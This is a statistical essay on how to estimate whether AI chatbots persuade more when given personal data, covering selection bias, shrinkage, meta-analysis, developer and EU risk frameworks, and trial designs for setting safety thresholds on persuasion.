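Searching for subgroups becomes more dangerous when the results decide who gets which message. Suppose a campaign has eight messages, and each moves everyone by exactly 5 points, so targeting is worthless. The campaign doesn't know this, so it splits its test audience into 20 segments by age, party and so on, and tests every message on every segment, which makes 160 cells. Each cell's average has a standard error of 2 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that takes about 156 people per cell, or 25,000 in total.

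The campaign picks the message with the highest average in each segment. The highest of eight independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 1.42 standard errors above their true value, so the chosen messages seem to work 2.85 points better than they do. The best generic message also benefits from luck, but much less. Its estimate averages over 20 segments, so its standard error is only $2/\sqrt{20} = 0.45$ points, and the highest of eight such estimates is on average 0.64 points too high. The apparent gain from targeting is the difference:

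$$1.42 \times 2 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\right) \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

A held-out test removes the effect of luck in the group used to choose the messages. The campaign freezes its rule for matching messages to segments, recruits new people, and randomly gives half of them the message the rule picks for their segment and the other half the best generic message. Chance results that made a message look good in the first group don't carry over to the new one.

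| | True effect | Average estimate in the first sample | Average estimate with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message picked for each segment | 5.0 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Best generic message | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Apparent gain from targeting | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

A single held-out test on 5,000 new people would show some gain or loss by chance. The standard error of the gain would be about 0.7 points, so the campaign would usually measure a gain between −1.4 and +1.4 points. It would measure a gain of 2.2 points or more only about once in a thousand tests.

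This false gain grows with the number of segments. If the campaign divided the same 25,000 people into 5 segments, the false gain would be 0.8 points, and with 80 segments it would be 5.1. A campaign that never tests its rule on new people will therefore think targeting improves with every fact it adds about its audience. Tappin and colleagues did test their rules on new people in their advertising study. Targeting on several traits was no better than targeting on one, according to MIT News.

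The estimate from the first sample is almost useless even when targeting works. Suppose the messages' true effects vary between segments with a standard deviation of 1 point. A campaign that knew these effects exactly could gain 1.1 points from targeting. A rule learned from the campaign's noisy data gains only 0.5 points, because it often picks the wrong message. But the gain estimated from the first sample is 2.5 points, close to the 2.2 points it would be if targeting were worthless.

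### What preregistration and corrections can do

Preregistration addresses forking paths by fixing $\phi$ before the data can influence it. But a plan only to "compare personalized and generic messages" leaves most of the 720 analyses open. A useful plan specifies the outcome, the exclusions, how to pool issues, and any subgroups. Preregistration also doesn't correct a bad comparison, such as one that uses a weak generic message.

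When a plan includes several tests, a correction for multiplicity can keep the overall error rate at 5%. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For six subgroups, each *P* value would have to be below 0.0083. This makes real effects harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the usual threshold has about 56% power at 0.0083, and a test with 10% power has about 3%. The correction also requires an honest count of the tests. The team that reported only its result for partisans ran one test, but there is no way to calculate how many others it might have run with different data.

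Another remedy is to run every reasonable analysis and show all the results, which researchers call a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. If the gain is positive in 700 of the 720 analyses, the choice of exclusions clearly didn't create it. But all 720 come from the same experiment, so an unlucky random assignment or a weak generic prompt can affect every one. The team also decides which analyses count as reasonable. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that agreement across a hand-picked set of analyses therefore puts no limit on the error. A multiverse analysis works best when each comparison answers the same question, so one about the gain over a generic message would leave out the wrongly targeted group.

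### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

Sample splitting creates a held-out test within a single experiment. The team explores one half of the data freely, writes down a rule or hypothesis, and tests it once on the other half. Halving the data increases the standard error by 41%, and the result depends partly on how people are divided between the halves. If the team changes its rule after seeing the result and tests again on the same half, that half is no longer a held-out test.

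Cross-fitting wastes less data. The team divides the sample into, say, five parts, develops a rule on four of them and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this until it has tested a rule on each part, then combines the five results. The final estimate therefore uses every participant's data, and the team never applies a rule to people whose answers helped to choose it.

Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to estimate how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best settings from their experiments. There were more than a hundred combinations of model, training method, prompt and personalization, so chance would considerably inflate the highest raw average. The team predicted the attitude change for each combination with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each conversation's prediction came from a forest that was not trained on that conversation.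 In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, people's attitudes actually moved by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2.

The 15.9 is a much fairer estimate than the highest raw average because luck in a person's own answers could not get their conversation selected. It still depends on the decision to take 500 conversations, since a stricter cut might have found an even more persuasive group but measured it less precisely. The new data also came from the same experiments, so cross-fitting can't show whether the combination would work as well in another country or a year later. The method selected settings for the AI rather than messages for particular people. Personalization was one of those settings, but the 6.5-point advantage is for the whole combination,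 so it doesn't show how much personal data contributed. The same procedure could evaluate a targeting rule if the forest also received people's traits and the team compared the resulting choices with the best single setting for everyone.

### Preregistering for the next model

Ordinary preregistration offers little protection when the model is already available, because a researcher can privately try many prompts before filing a plan. Thomas and colleagues propose using a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then preregisters the prompts, settings, analysis and precise rules for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory run uses the first eligible model released afterwards.

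They tested the idea on two labelling tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and almost certainly none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and neither the first nor the second day was systematically lower. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and noted which ones produced a false finding. On the next model released, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% overall. The team also followed its own protocol by preregistering in March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of seven false findings disappeared on it.

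These figures look less impressive given the overall error rate. For the diaries, a finding counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time in 100 comparisons, which can easily happen by chance. By that standard, 24% of the study's valid results were false findings. A combination that had just produced a false finding produced another on the next model 27% of the time, so the next model was close to a fresh test, as the team intended. But an error rate of about a quarter is too high, so the protocol also needs a proper statistical threshold, which would have been 59% for this task.

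Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not prevent false findings, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced one with at least one combination. For someone who preregistered on a random day during the study, the median wait for a newer model was only about ten days.

Nobody has yet tried this protocol in a persuasion experiment. It would stop a team from choosing the model on which personalization happened to look best, and it would show whether a gain persists on a different model, which matters when models are replaced every few months. But a failure would be hard to interpret. The original gain could have been a false positive, or the new model could argue so well without personal data that adding it no longer helps. Prompts tuned for the old model may also work poorly on the new one, and if the generic prompt loses more effectiveness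 than the personalized one, personalization will falsely appear to help. The team could reduce this risk by preregistering a procedure for improving both prompts equally on the new model, using pilot participants whose answers are excluded from the final test.

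## Why early estimates shrink

The first published estimate of an effect is often larger than later ones, even when the original team fixed its whole analysis in advance. Researchers use the word "shrinkage" for two different things. An estimate can shrink because chance made it too large, and a bigger study or a statistical correction brings it closer to the true effect, which hasn't changed. The effect itself can also shrink, because people forget what persuaded them or because the same message reaches a less attentive audience. Both could happen to the gain from personalization. A larger sample helps correct an exaggerated estimate, but researchers can learn whether the gain lasts only by measuring people again later.

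### Significant results from small studies

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain why small studies exaggerate. Their estimates vary a lot by chance, and only extreme ones reach statistical significance. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend calculating two quantities besides power. The type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or expected type M error (M for magnitude), is how many times too large the significant estimates are on average. For a true effect $\beta$ and an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$, it is

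$$\text{exaggeration ratio} = \frac{E\big(|b| \;\big|\; |b| > 1.96\,s\big)}{|\beta|}$$

Suppose personalization really adds 0.43 points, as the British project estimated, and a team measures the gain with a standard error of 1 point. The team's estimate is significant only if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. It will be above 1.96 in 6.3% of such studies and below −1.96 in 0.8%, so the power is about 7%. About one significant result in eight wrongly suggests that personalization backfires. The significant estimates have an average size of 2.4 points, about 5.5 times the true effect, and even the smallest is 4.6 times the true effect.

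The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points in people's answers and no adjustment for their earlier opinions.

| People per version | Standard error | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 2.0 | 5.5% | 4.7 points (11 times too large) | 27% |
| 1,250 | 1.0 | 7% | 2.4 points (5.5 times) | 12% |
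| 5,000 | 0.5 | 14% | 1.2 points (2.9 times) | 2% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 41% | 0.7 points (1.6 times) | Below 0.1% |

These problems would be much milder if the true gain were larger. If personalization added 2 points, a standard error of 1 would give 52% power, and significant estimates would average only 1.4 times the true gain. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%.

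Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (*P* = 0.015). Earlier research on births suggests that any real difference is well under one percentage point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of this size would be about eight times too large on average, and would have the wrong sign about one time in five.

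Gelman and Carlin take the assumed true effect from outside the study because a study's own significant estimate is likely to be inflated. New research planned around such an estimate is likely to be too small, a problem van Zwet and Cator (2020) warn about for pilot studies in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. A team that planned around the 2.4-point estimate in the worked case would recruit about 1,700 people per version to get 80% power. If the true gain were 0.43 points, the new study's power would be about 8%.

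Van Zwet and Cator proved that exaggeration always grows as power falls. They also proved that when power is 50% or less, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the worked case, only 53% of these intervals contain it. A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse, because an estimate must be more extreme to pass. With the Bonferroni threshold for six tests, the exaggeration ratio in the worked case rises from 5.5 to about 7.

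In the correction to their study of debates between people and GPT-4, Salvi and colleagues attribute the non-significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data to "limited statistical power". That is a fair explanation, but low power also weakens the case for a large gain. With a standard error like theirs, an estimate had to reach about 53% higher odds to be significant, so if the true gain were small, a significant result would have greatly exaggerated it. Gelman and Carlin complain that researchers often use low power to excuse a result that isn't significant, when it should also make them doubt results that are.

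*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two error rates help little with designing studies or interpreting their results. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters, and correcting estimates for bias. In the blog post *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) writes that he would not typically use the two error rates himself, because he prefers not to summarize results by statistical significance at all. But as long as journals, abstracts and headlines favour significant results, readers need some idea of how inflated those results may be.

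### Selection before and after publication

Van Zwet and Cator examined more than a million confidence intervals from Medline, a database of biomedical papers, and converted each into a *z*-value, the estimate divided by its standard error. Values between −2 and 2, which are roughly the non-significant ones, were strikingly rare. The pair then collected 732 *z*-values from 51 papers in a way meant to avoid favoring significant results, and small values were the most common in that sample. Much of the gap in the published record therefore probably comes from researchers and journals leaving out non-significant results.

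Suppose many teams run the study in the worked case, and journals publish every significant result in favour of personalization but only one in five of the other results. The published estimates will average about 0.83 points, nearly twice the true gain, even if every team analyses its data perfectly.

Reporting the best of several versions also inflates estimates, even without a significance test. Suppose a team compares five personalized prompts with one generic prompt, using groups of equal size. Each personalized prompt really adds 0.43 points, and each comparison has a standard error of 1 point. On average, the best of the five will appear to add about 1.25 points. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this bias in their headline figure by averaging over all their methods of personalization.

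Selective publication may be less common in research on personalized AI than elsewhere, because null results have contradicted a popular fear and attracted attention. Hackenburg and Margetts published theirs in *PNAS*, a leading journal, as did Argyle and colleagues. Caffier and colleagues reported both of their donation experiments, although they found a significant benefit from personalization only in the second. If they had published only the second, the estimated gain for GPT-4.5's posts would be 0.27 cents instead of about 0.15.

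### Correcting an estimate

A method called empirical Bayes shrinkage corrects a noisy estimate by using the results of similar studies. Let $b$ be a study's estimate and $s$ its standard error. Let $\mu$ be the average effect in comparable studies, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true effects between those studies. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(b - \mu)$$

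The fraction is the weight given to the study's own result. It is close to 1 when the study is precise or the true effects vary a lot, and close to 0 when the study is noisy and the true effects are similar. The method is called "empirical" because $\mu$ and $\tau$ come from data rather than from a researcher's prior beliefs.

Suppose a new study finds a personalization gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2. Comparable studies have an average gain of 1 point, and their true gains have a standard deviation of 1. The weight on the new study's result is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the corrected gain is $1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2$ points. This is just below the study's 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 9.9. If the standard error were 0.5 instead, the weight would be 0.8 and the corrected gain would be 5 points.

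The same formula raises estimates below the average. With the same $\mu$ and $\tau$, Hackenburg and Margetts's estimate of −1.37 points would become about zero.

Van Zwet and Cator explain that whether an estimate is biased depends on what one holds fixed. If researchers held the true gain fixed and repeated the same study many times, the raw estimates would average out to the truth and the corrected ones would not. But a reader has a single estimate and wants to know the likely truth behind it, so the estimate is what should be held fixed. Among all studies that report a gain of 6 points, the true gains average less than 6, and the corrected figure is right on average if $\mu$ and $\tau$ are right.

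In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) applied this idea to 23,747 medical trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They estimated that the median trial had only 13% power to detect its true effect. If such a trial reaches significance, its estimate is on average 2.9 times too large. They don't conclude that the trials were badly planned, because a trial with plenty of power to detect a useful benefit has low power if the treatment does very little. Their correction shrinks each estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on its *z*-value.

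### When the correction misleads

The correction assumes the new study is exchangeable with the older ones, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests its effect should be larger or smaller than theirs. Van Zwet and colleagues expect both Bayesian and traditional statisticians to object to treating a trial as one of tens of thousands in a database. They offer the result as a supplement to other analyses rather than a replacement.

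How much an estimate shrinks can depend heavily on the choice of comparison studies. Salvi and colleagues' corrected estimate of 48.7% higher odds equals about 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 3, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. With the figures from the medical trials, it would shrink to 3.4 points, or about 28% higher odds. If the true gains in the comparison studies averaged 0.43 points with a standard deviation of 1, it would shrink to 0.9 points. Neither answer is clearly correct, because medical treatments are a poor guide to personalization and nobody knows how much its true gains vary.

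Pooling is especially risky if studies with rich data differ in kind from those with thin data. Suppose ten experiments used age and party and found gains near zero, and then one gave a chatbot a year of private conversations and found a gain of 6 points. Pulling that result towards the other ten could hide a real danger. A better method would estimate a separate average for each kind of data, but this is hard to do with only one or two studies of each kind.

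The average can also be too high. If journals have left out small effects, the correction pulls new results towards an inflated figure. The same can happen when the averaged studies used a different design from the new one. For example, the average that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found for motivational matching includes many comparisons with mismatched messages, so using it to correct a comparison with a generic message would probably push the estimate up.

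### Do the personalization studies fit the pattern?

If chance explains most of the differences between studies, the precise studies should agree and the small ones should scatter widely above and below them. The table gives rough figures on a 0 to 100 scale for seven studies that measured opinions or decisions. For studies that reported odds, the conversion to this scale assumes a standard deviation of 25 points.

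| Study | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, messages | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | −1.7 | 2.4 |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | +5.5 | 3.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, investments | +9.8 | 3.6 |
| Wei and colleagues, headset | +9.5 | 4.3 |
| Timm and colleagues, debates | −5.0 | 5.5 |

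The pattern is roughly as expected. Every estimate larger than 2 points in either direction has a standard error of at least 3 points. Argyle and colleagues' fairly precise experiments found no clear gain. Sample size alone is a poor guide to precision. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 participants, but their standard error was slightly larger than in the worked case.

Chance does not explain everything, though. If the true gain were 0.43 points in every study, the results for the flood budget, both sets of debates and written messages would be unsurprising, but the headset and investment results would be 2.1 and 2.6 standard errors above that value. These two experiments also had unusually weak generic chatbots, so part of their apparent gain may be real but have little to do with personal data.

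The headset experiment is also so small that a statistically significant result could greatly exaggerate the effect. If its adaptive chatbot actually moved people 3 points further, significant results from studies this imprecise would average about 10 points, close to what Wei and colleagues found.

Early estimates don't always shrink. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* first estimated how much a mismatch in openness lowers an advertisement's rating by having 440 people each rate ten advertisements. With that many ratings, the estimate was more than seven standard errors from zero, so it was unlikely to be much too large. When Simchon and colleagues repeated the study with more people, the effect was slightly larger.

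### What the existing meta-analysis covers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, compares models with people, so it doesn't provide an average gain from personalization or the variance in that gain between studies. It pools 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and finds almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (*g* = 0.02, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.09, where *g* is a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples). Its only estimate for personalized AI comes from Salvi and colleagues' comparison with human opponents. The search required a human comparison, which excluded experiments that only compared personalized and generic AI.

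The true effects varied a great deal. The researchers attribute about 76% of the variation between estimates to real differences between studies rather than sampling error. A statistical model that included the type of AI, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation explained 82% of the variance between studies, but it estimated six coefficients from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitted. It also implied that, other things being equal, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

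Two checks for publication bias gave conflicting results. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report different results from larger ones, was significant (*P* = 0.018). The trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies would have to be added to make the results symmetrical, found none missing. Twelve estimates are too few for either check to be conclusive.

The pooled estimate comparing models with humans also became outdated quickly. As the researchers added studies in chronological order, the average moved from a slight human advantage to roughly zero, and in 2026 AI beat even elite debaters. Adjusting the 2026 result towards the 2025 average would have been a mistake, because the models had improved. The average for personalization could also become outdated if future models make much better use of personal data.

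Newer reviews mostly address other questions, judging by their titles. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites one on automated ways of measuring persuasiveness and another on the risks of manipulation and deception. The British project's average across its own experiments is still the closest thing to a pooled estimate of the personalization gain, but it covers only one research programme in one country.

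### How long the effect lasts

Even an accurately estimated gain could fade over time. In the first British experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in a set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% in a set covering a much wider range. Both figures are based on people who answered both times, so the drop isn't simply due to a change in who responded. With only one follow-up, it is unclear whether the remaining effect was stable or still fading.

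These figures describe the effect of the whole conversation. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long the personalization gain itself lasts. If it faded at the same rate, a gain of 0.43 points would shrink to about 0.17 after a month. Detecting a gain that small with 80% power would take about three times as many conversations as the entire British project, and every participant would have to return after a month.

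There is no strong reason to assume that the gain from personalization fades at the same rate as the generic effect. An argument tied to someone's own life might be easier to remember, or it might depend on a mood that soon passes. Small differences in how much of each effect lasts would change the gap between them. Suppose a generic conversation moves people 8.5 points and a personalized one 8.93, a gap of 0.43. If 39% of the generic effect and 42% of the personalized effect remain after a month, the gap is still about 0.44 points. If 39% of both remains, it falls to 0.17.

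An exaggerated first estimate can also make a lasting effect seem to fade. Suppose a small study finds a statistically significant gain of 2.4 points when the true gain is a constant 0.43. If the chance errors in the first measurement and a follow-up were independent, the follow-up would find 0.43 points on average, and more than 80% of the gain would seem to have disappeared. Measuring the same people twice reduces this problem, because some chance differences between the groups persist. The British figures are much less vulnerable to it, because the immediate effect was far too large to be mostly due to chance.

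Persuasion can weaken when the setting changes, even if no time passes. Argyle and colleagues expect that effects like theirs might shrink outside a survey, where people have more distractions. Hackenburg and colleagues say that long conversations full of facts persuade best, but that people may be least willing to sustain them voluntarily. The very small effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion is consistent with these concerns. However, the gain from personalization does not necessarily shrink in proportion to the overall effect.

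## Study designs that could support a safety threshold

A safety threshold is a level of a capability at which a developer or regulator has agreed in advance to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. A threshold for personalization would require a decision about how large a gain in persuasiveness matters, and a study precise enough to show whether a model has reached it. The policies of the leading developers and the European Union (EU) do not yet include such a threshold.

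### How developers and regulators treat persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It defined four levels of persuasion risk by comparison with human persuasion. A "low" model produced content about as persuasive as a poor article, and a "medium" model matched an ordinary opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model was as powerful as "a country-wide change agent", and a "critical" model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above "medium" after safeguards.

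These definitions contained no numbers and did not mention personal data. A model that beats elite debaters is clearly more persuasive than a random person, but it would be hard to say whether it had reached the high level, because nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including the potential to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning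 and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, published in May to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU requirements. The framework defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. That is reasonable for influence operations, which investigators can trace through accounts and posts. But ordinary monitoring cannot show how much a personal profile adds to persuasion, because nobody randomizes which users'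 profiles the model can see.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in additional severe harm. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the definition concerns a model's whole effect. It doesn't quantify "substantially" or mention personalization.

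In *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google representative told Axios about a new set of manipulation tests that included human participants. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers measured people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. The researchers then measured attitudes and behaviour and debriefed everyone. Comparing these groups can show how manipulative a model is, but not how much of the effect depends on personal data.

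Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 in response to a California law it had endorsed. The framework covers harmful manipulation, among other risks. Under its broader *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also adds safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability.

The EU comes closest to addressing personalization directly. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as using means such as persuasion, deception and "personalised targeting". Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for manipulation, including at least one that the model has not reached, but they choose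 the measure and the numbers themselves. OpenAI's framework is the public summary of what it does under the Code, but it has no tiers for manipulation. The fuller version for regulators may include them.

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* welcomes the Code's reference to harmful manipulation but calls the framing too vague to capture the risks to elections. The AI Act itself bans some manipulative techniques, even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice falls under the ban only if it meets several conditions at once, some of them highly subjective. Regulators can punish clear abuses under such a ban, but a developer can't use it to decide whether the next model needs stricter rules on personal data.

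### Two threshold questions

A threshold could apply to how persuasive a model is in total, or to how much more persuasive it becomes with personal data. The total is the difference between the model's most persuasive version and a control group that it does not try to persuade:

$$T = \max\big(\bar{Y}_{\text{personalized}},\; \bar{Y}_{\text{strong generic}}\big) - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

The maximum is there because personalization sometimes makes a model less persuasive. The threshold for personal data applies to the personalization gain, $G$. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator set a limit of 12 points for the total and 1 point for the gain.

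| Model | Generic effect | Personalized effect | Total over 12? | Gain over 1? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.3 | No | No | No new safeguards |
| B | 15.0 | 15.4 | Yes | No | Restrict persuasive uses in general |
| C | 4.0 | 7.0 | No | Yes | Consider limits on personal data |
| D | 11.0 | 13.0 | Yes | Yes | Limit personal data, which brings the total under 12 |

A regulator who measured only the total would treat B and D alike, although keeping personal data from B would barely make it less persuasive. If the regulator measured only the gain, they would worry about C and ignore B, which is more than twice as persuasive. The British project's averages were 8.5 points without personalization and 0.43 more with it, so they resemble A or B depending on the limit for the total.

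Statistics cannot determine either limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their levels by severe harm, while a persuasion trial measures points on an attitude scale, and nobody knows how many points would swing an election or cause a given financial loss. One way to choose a limit for the gain is to compare it with the effects of changes that developers already make without special review. If the GPT-4o update that added 3.5 points in the British project needed no extra safeguards, it would be odd to demand them for a half-point gain from personal data. But restrictions on data are often easy to apply and also protect privacy, which is a reason to set a stricter limit. Below, I use a limit of 1 point because it is larger than the best current estimate and small enough to be worth ruling out.

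### A trial that could settle the question about personal data

The trial needs four kinds of group. In the control group, the chatbot discusses something unrelated. The other groups use a strong generic version, an accurately personalized version or a wrongly targeted version. The result depends on comparing the accurately personalized version with the strong generic one.

Before the trial begins, the team has to put equal effort into making the generic and personalized versions as persuasive as it can. Both versions should have the same model, number of candidate prompts, number of pilot participants, number of drafts per reply and length limits. Assigning separate people to each version, with a bonus for the more persuasive result, also helps, because a team that expects personalization to win may neglect the generic prompt. The wrongly targeted version should use the personalized version's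 final prompt with the profile of another randomly chosen participant, rather than an invented opposite profile.

Every participant should provide the same data, whichever group they end up in. One arrangement would be to have everyone fill in questionnaires and use a chatbot for ordinary tasks for several weeks, then randomize how much the persuading model sees:

- Thin data: age, gender, education, occupation and party.
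- Medium data: the same, plus opinions, values and personality scores.
- Rich data: all of these, plus a memory of the earlier conversations.

This keeps the people comparable at every level. Collecting the data weeks beforehand also ensures that people in the generic group haven't rehearsed their reasons just before the test. The main test should use the rich data, since the British project has already examined something close to the medium level. More data won't necessarily work better, so the designers should be free to leave out of the personalized version any data they found useless in the pilot.

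The primary outcome would be participants' attitude, measured on a 0 to 100 scale immediately after the conversation. The trial should also record a choice with real consequences, such as donating part of a payment or signing a petition. Detecting small differences in yes-or-no choices requires large groups. If 20% of people sign after a generic conversation, the trial would need about 6,500 people per group to detect a rise to 22% with 80% power, and nearly 26,000 per group to detect a rise to 21%.

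A follow-up after a month would show whether the effect lasts. The analysis should include, as far as possible, everyone the team assigned to a group, even those who drop out. A chatbot that seems to know too much about people could drive away the ones it failed to persuade, and counting only those who stayed would make personalization look more persuasive than it was.

The preregistered plan would name one contrast, one outcome and one limit. The team would develop its prompts, freeze them, and then run the decisive test on people and issues not used in development. New issues matter as much as new people because a prompt tuned on immigration and taxes may work only on those topics.

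### Detecting a gain and ruling one out

Most experiments ask whether the data are compatible with a gain of zero. The number of people required per group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gain. The residual standard deviation $\sigma$ is the spread in people's answers that remains after adjusting for their earlier answers. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the correlation between earlier and later answers is 0.77, $\sigma$ is about 16. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

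A safety decision usually needs the opposite kind of evidence, that the gain is *smaller* than some limit $M$. An equivalence test provides it by reversing the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gain is at least $M$, and the data have to contradict this. A full equivalence test checks a lower limit too, but a safety tester has no reason to worry that personalization makes a model much less persuasive, so one side is enough. The test amounts to calculating an upper confidence bound and checking that it is below the limit:

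$$\hat{G} + 1.645 \times \text{SE}(\hat{G}) < M$$

If the true gain is exactly $M$, this rule wrongly passes the model 5% of the time, and less often if the gain is larger. The number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{(M - \delta)^2}$$

with $z$ values of 1.645 and 0.84. The sample now depends on the distance between the true gain and the limit, rather than the distance between the true gain and zero.

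| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a gain of 2 points | 1,000 |
| Detect a gain of 1 point | 4,000 |
| Detect a gain of 0.43 points | 21,700 |
| Show that a gain of zero is below 1 point | 3,200 |
| Show that a gain of 0.43 points is below 1 point | 9,700 |
| Show that a gain of 0.8 points is below 1 point | 79,000 |

If the British estimate is right, showing that the gain is below 1 point takes fewer than half as many people as showing that it is above zero. If a model's true gain were just below that limit, showing that it is below would take an extremely large sample.

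With 9,700 people per group, the standard error is 0.23 points, so the model passes only if the estimated gain is below about 0.62 points. An estimate of 1.5 would have a lower bound of 1.12, which would show that the gain exceeds the limit. An estimate of 0.8 would have bounds of 0.42 and 1.18, so it would not show whether the gain is above or below the limit. The policy must state beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result. For other risks, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so, and the same rule would suit personalization.

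Basing the policy on upper bounds also removes an incentive to run small studies. Suppose personalization really adds 2 points and a developer tests it on 200 people per group. About three times in four, the study will find "no significant difference", which sounds reassuring. But the upper bound will fall below 1 point in only about one study in eighty. A developer who wants to pass therefore has to run a study large enough to give a precise estimate.

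The British project's 95% interval already lies below 1 point, but a new trial with newer models, richer personal data and the best available generic version would be worthwhile.

### Why participants cannot make up for too few issues

All of these sample sizes assume that the gain is the same on every issue. It probably isn't, and a regulator wants to know the average over all the issues on which someone might use the model. With $J$ randomly sampled issues and an equal share of the participants on each, the standard error is

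$$\text{SE}(\hat{G}) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{J}}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gain between issues. More participants shrink the first term only. With a million people and four issues, the team would know almost exactly how much personalization helped on those four, and still not know whether they were typical.

Hackenburg and Margetts's four estimates suggest a $\tau$ of very roughly 2.4 points after subtracting sampling error. The next table assumes that $\tau$ is 2 points and gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of showing that a true average gain of 0.43 points is below 1 point.

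| Issues | Smallest possible standard error | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | No number is enough |
| 50 | 0.28 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 0.20 | 40,800 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 15,700 |
| 707 (as in the British project) | 0.08 | 10,900 |

With fewer than about 77 issues, the test cannot reach 80% power, however many people take part. Adding issues is far cheaper than adding people, because a model can argue about a new issue at almost no cost. The team should draw the issues at random from a broad list, such as recent parliamentary votes and polling questions, because issues chosen by hand may favour one version. If a policy concerned only a fixed list of issues, such as the questions in one referendum, the second term would disappear.

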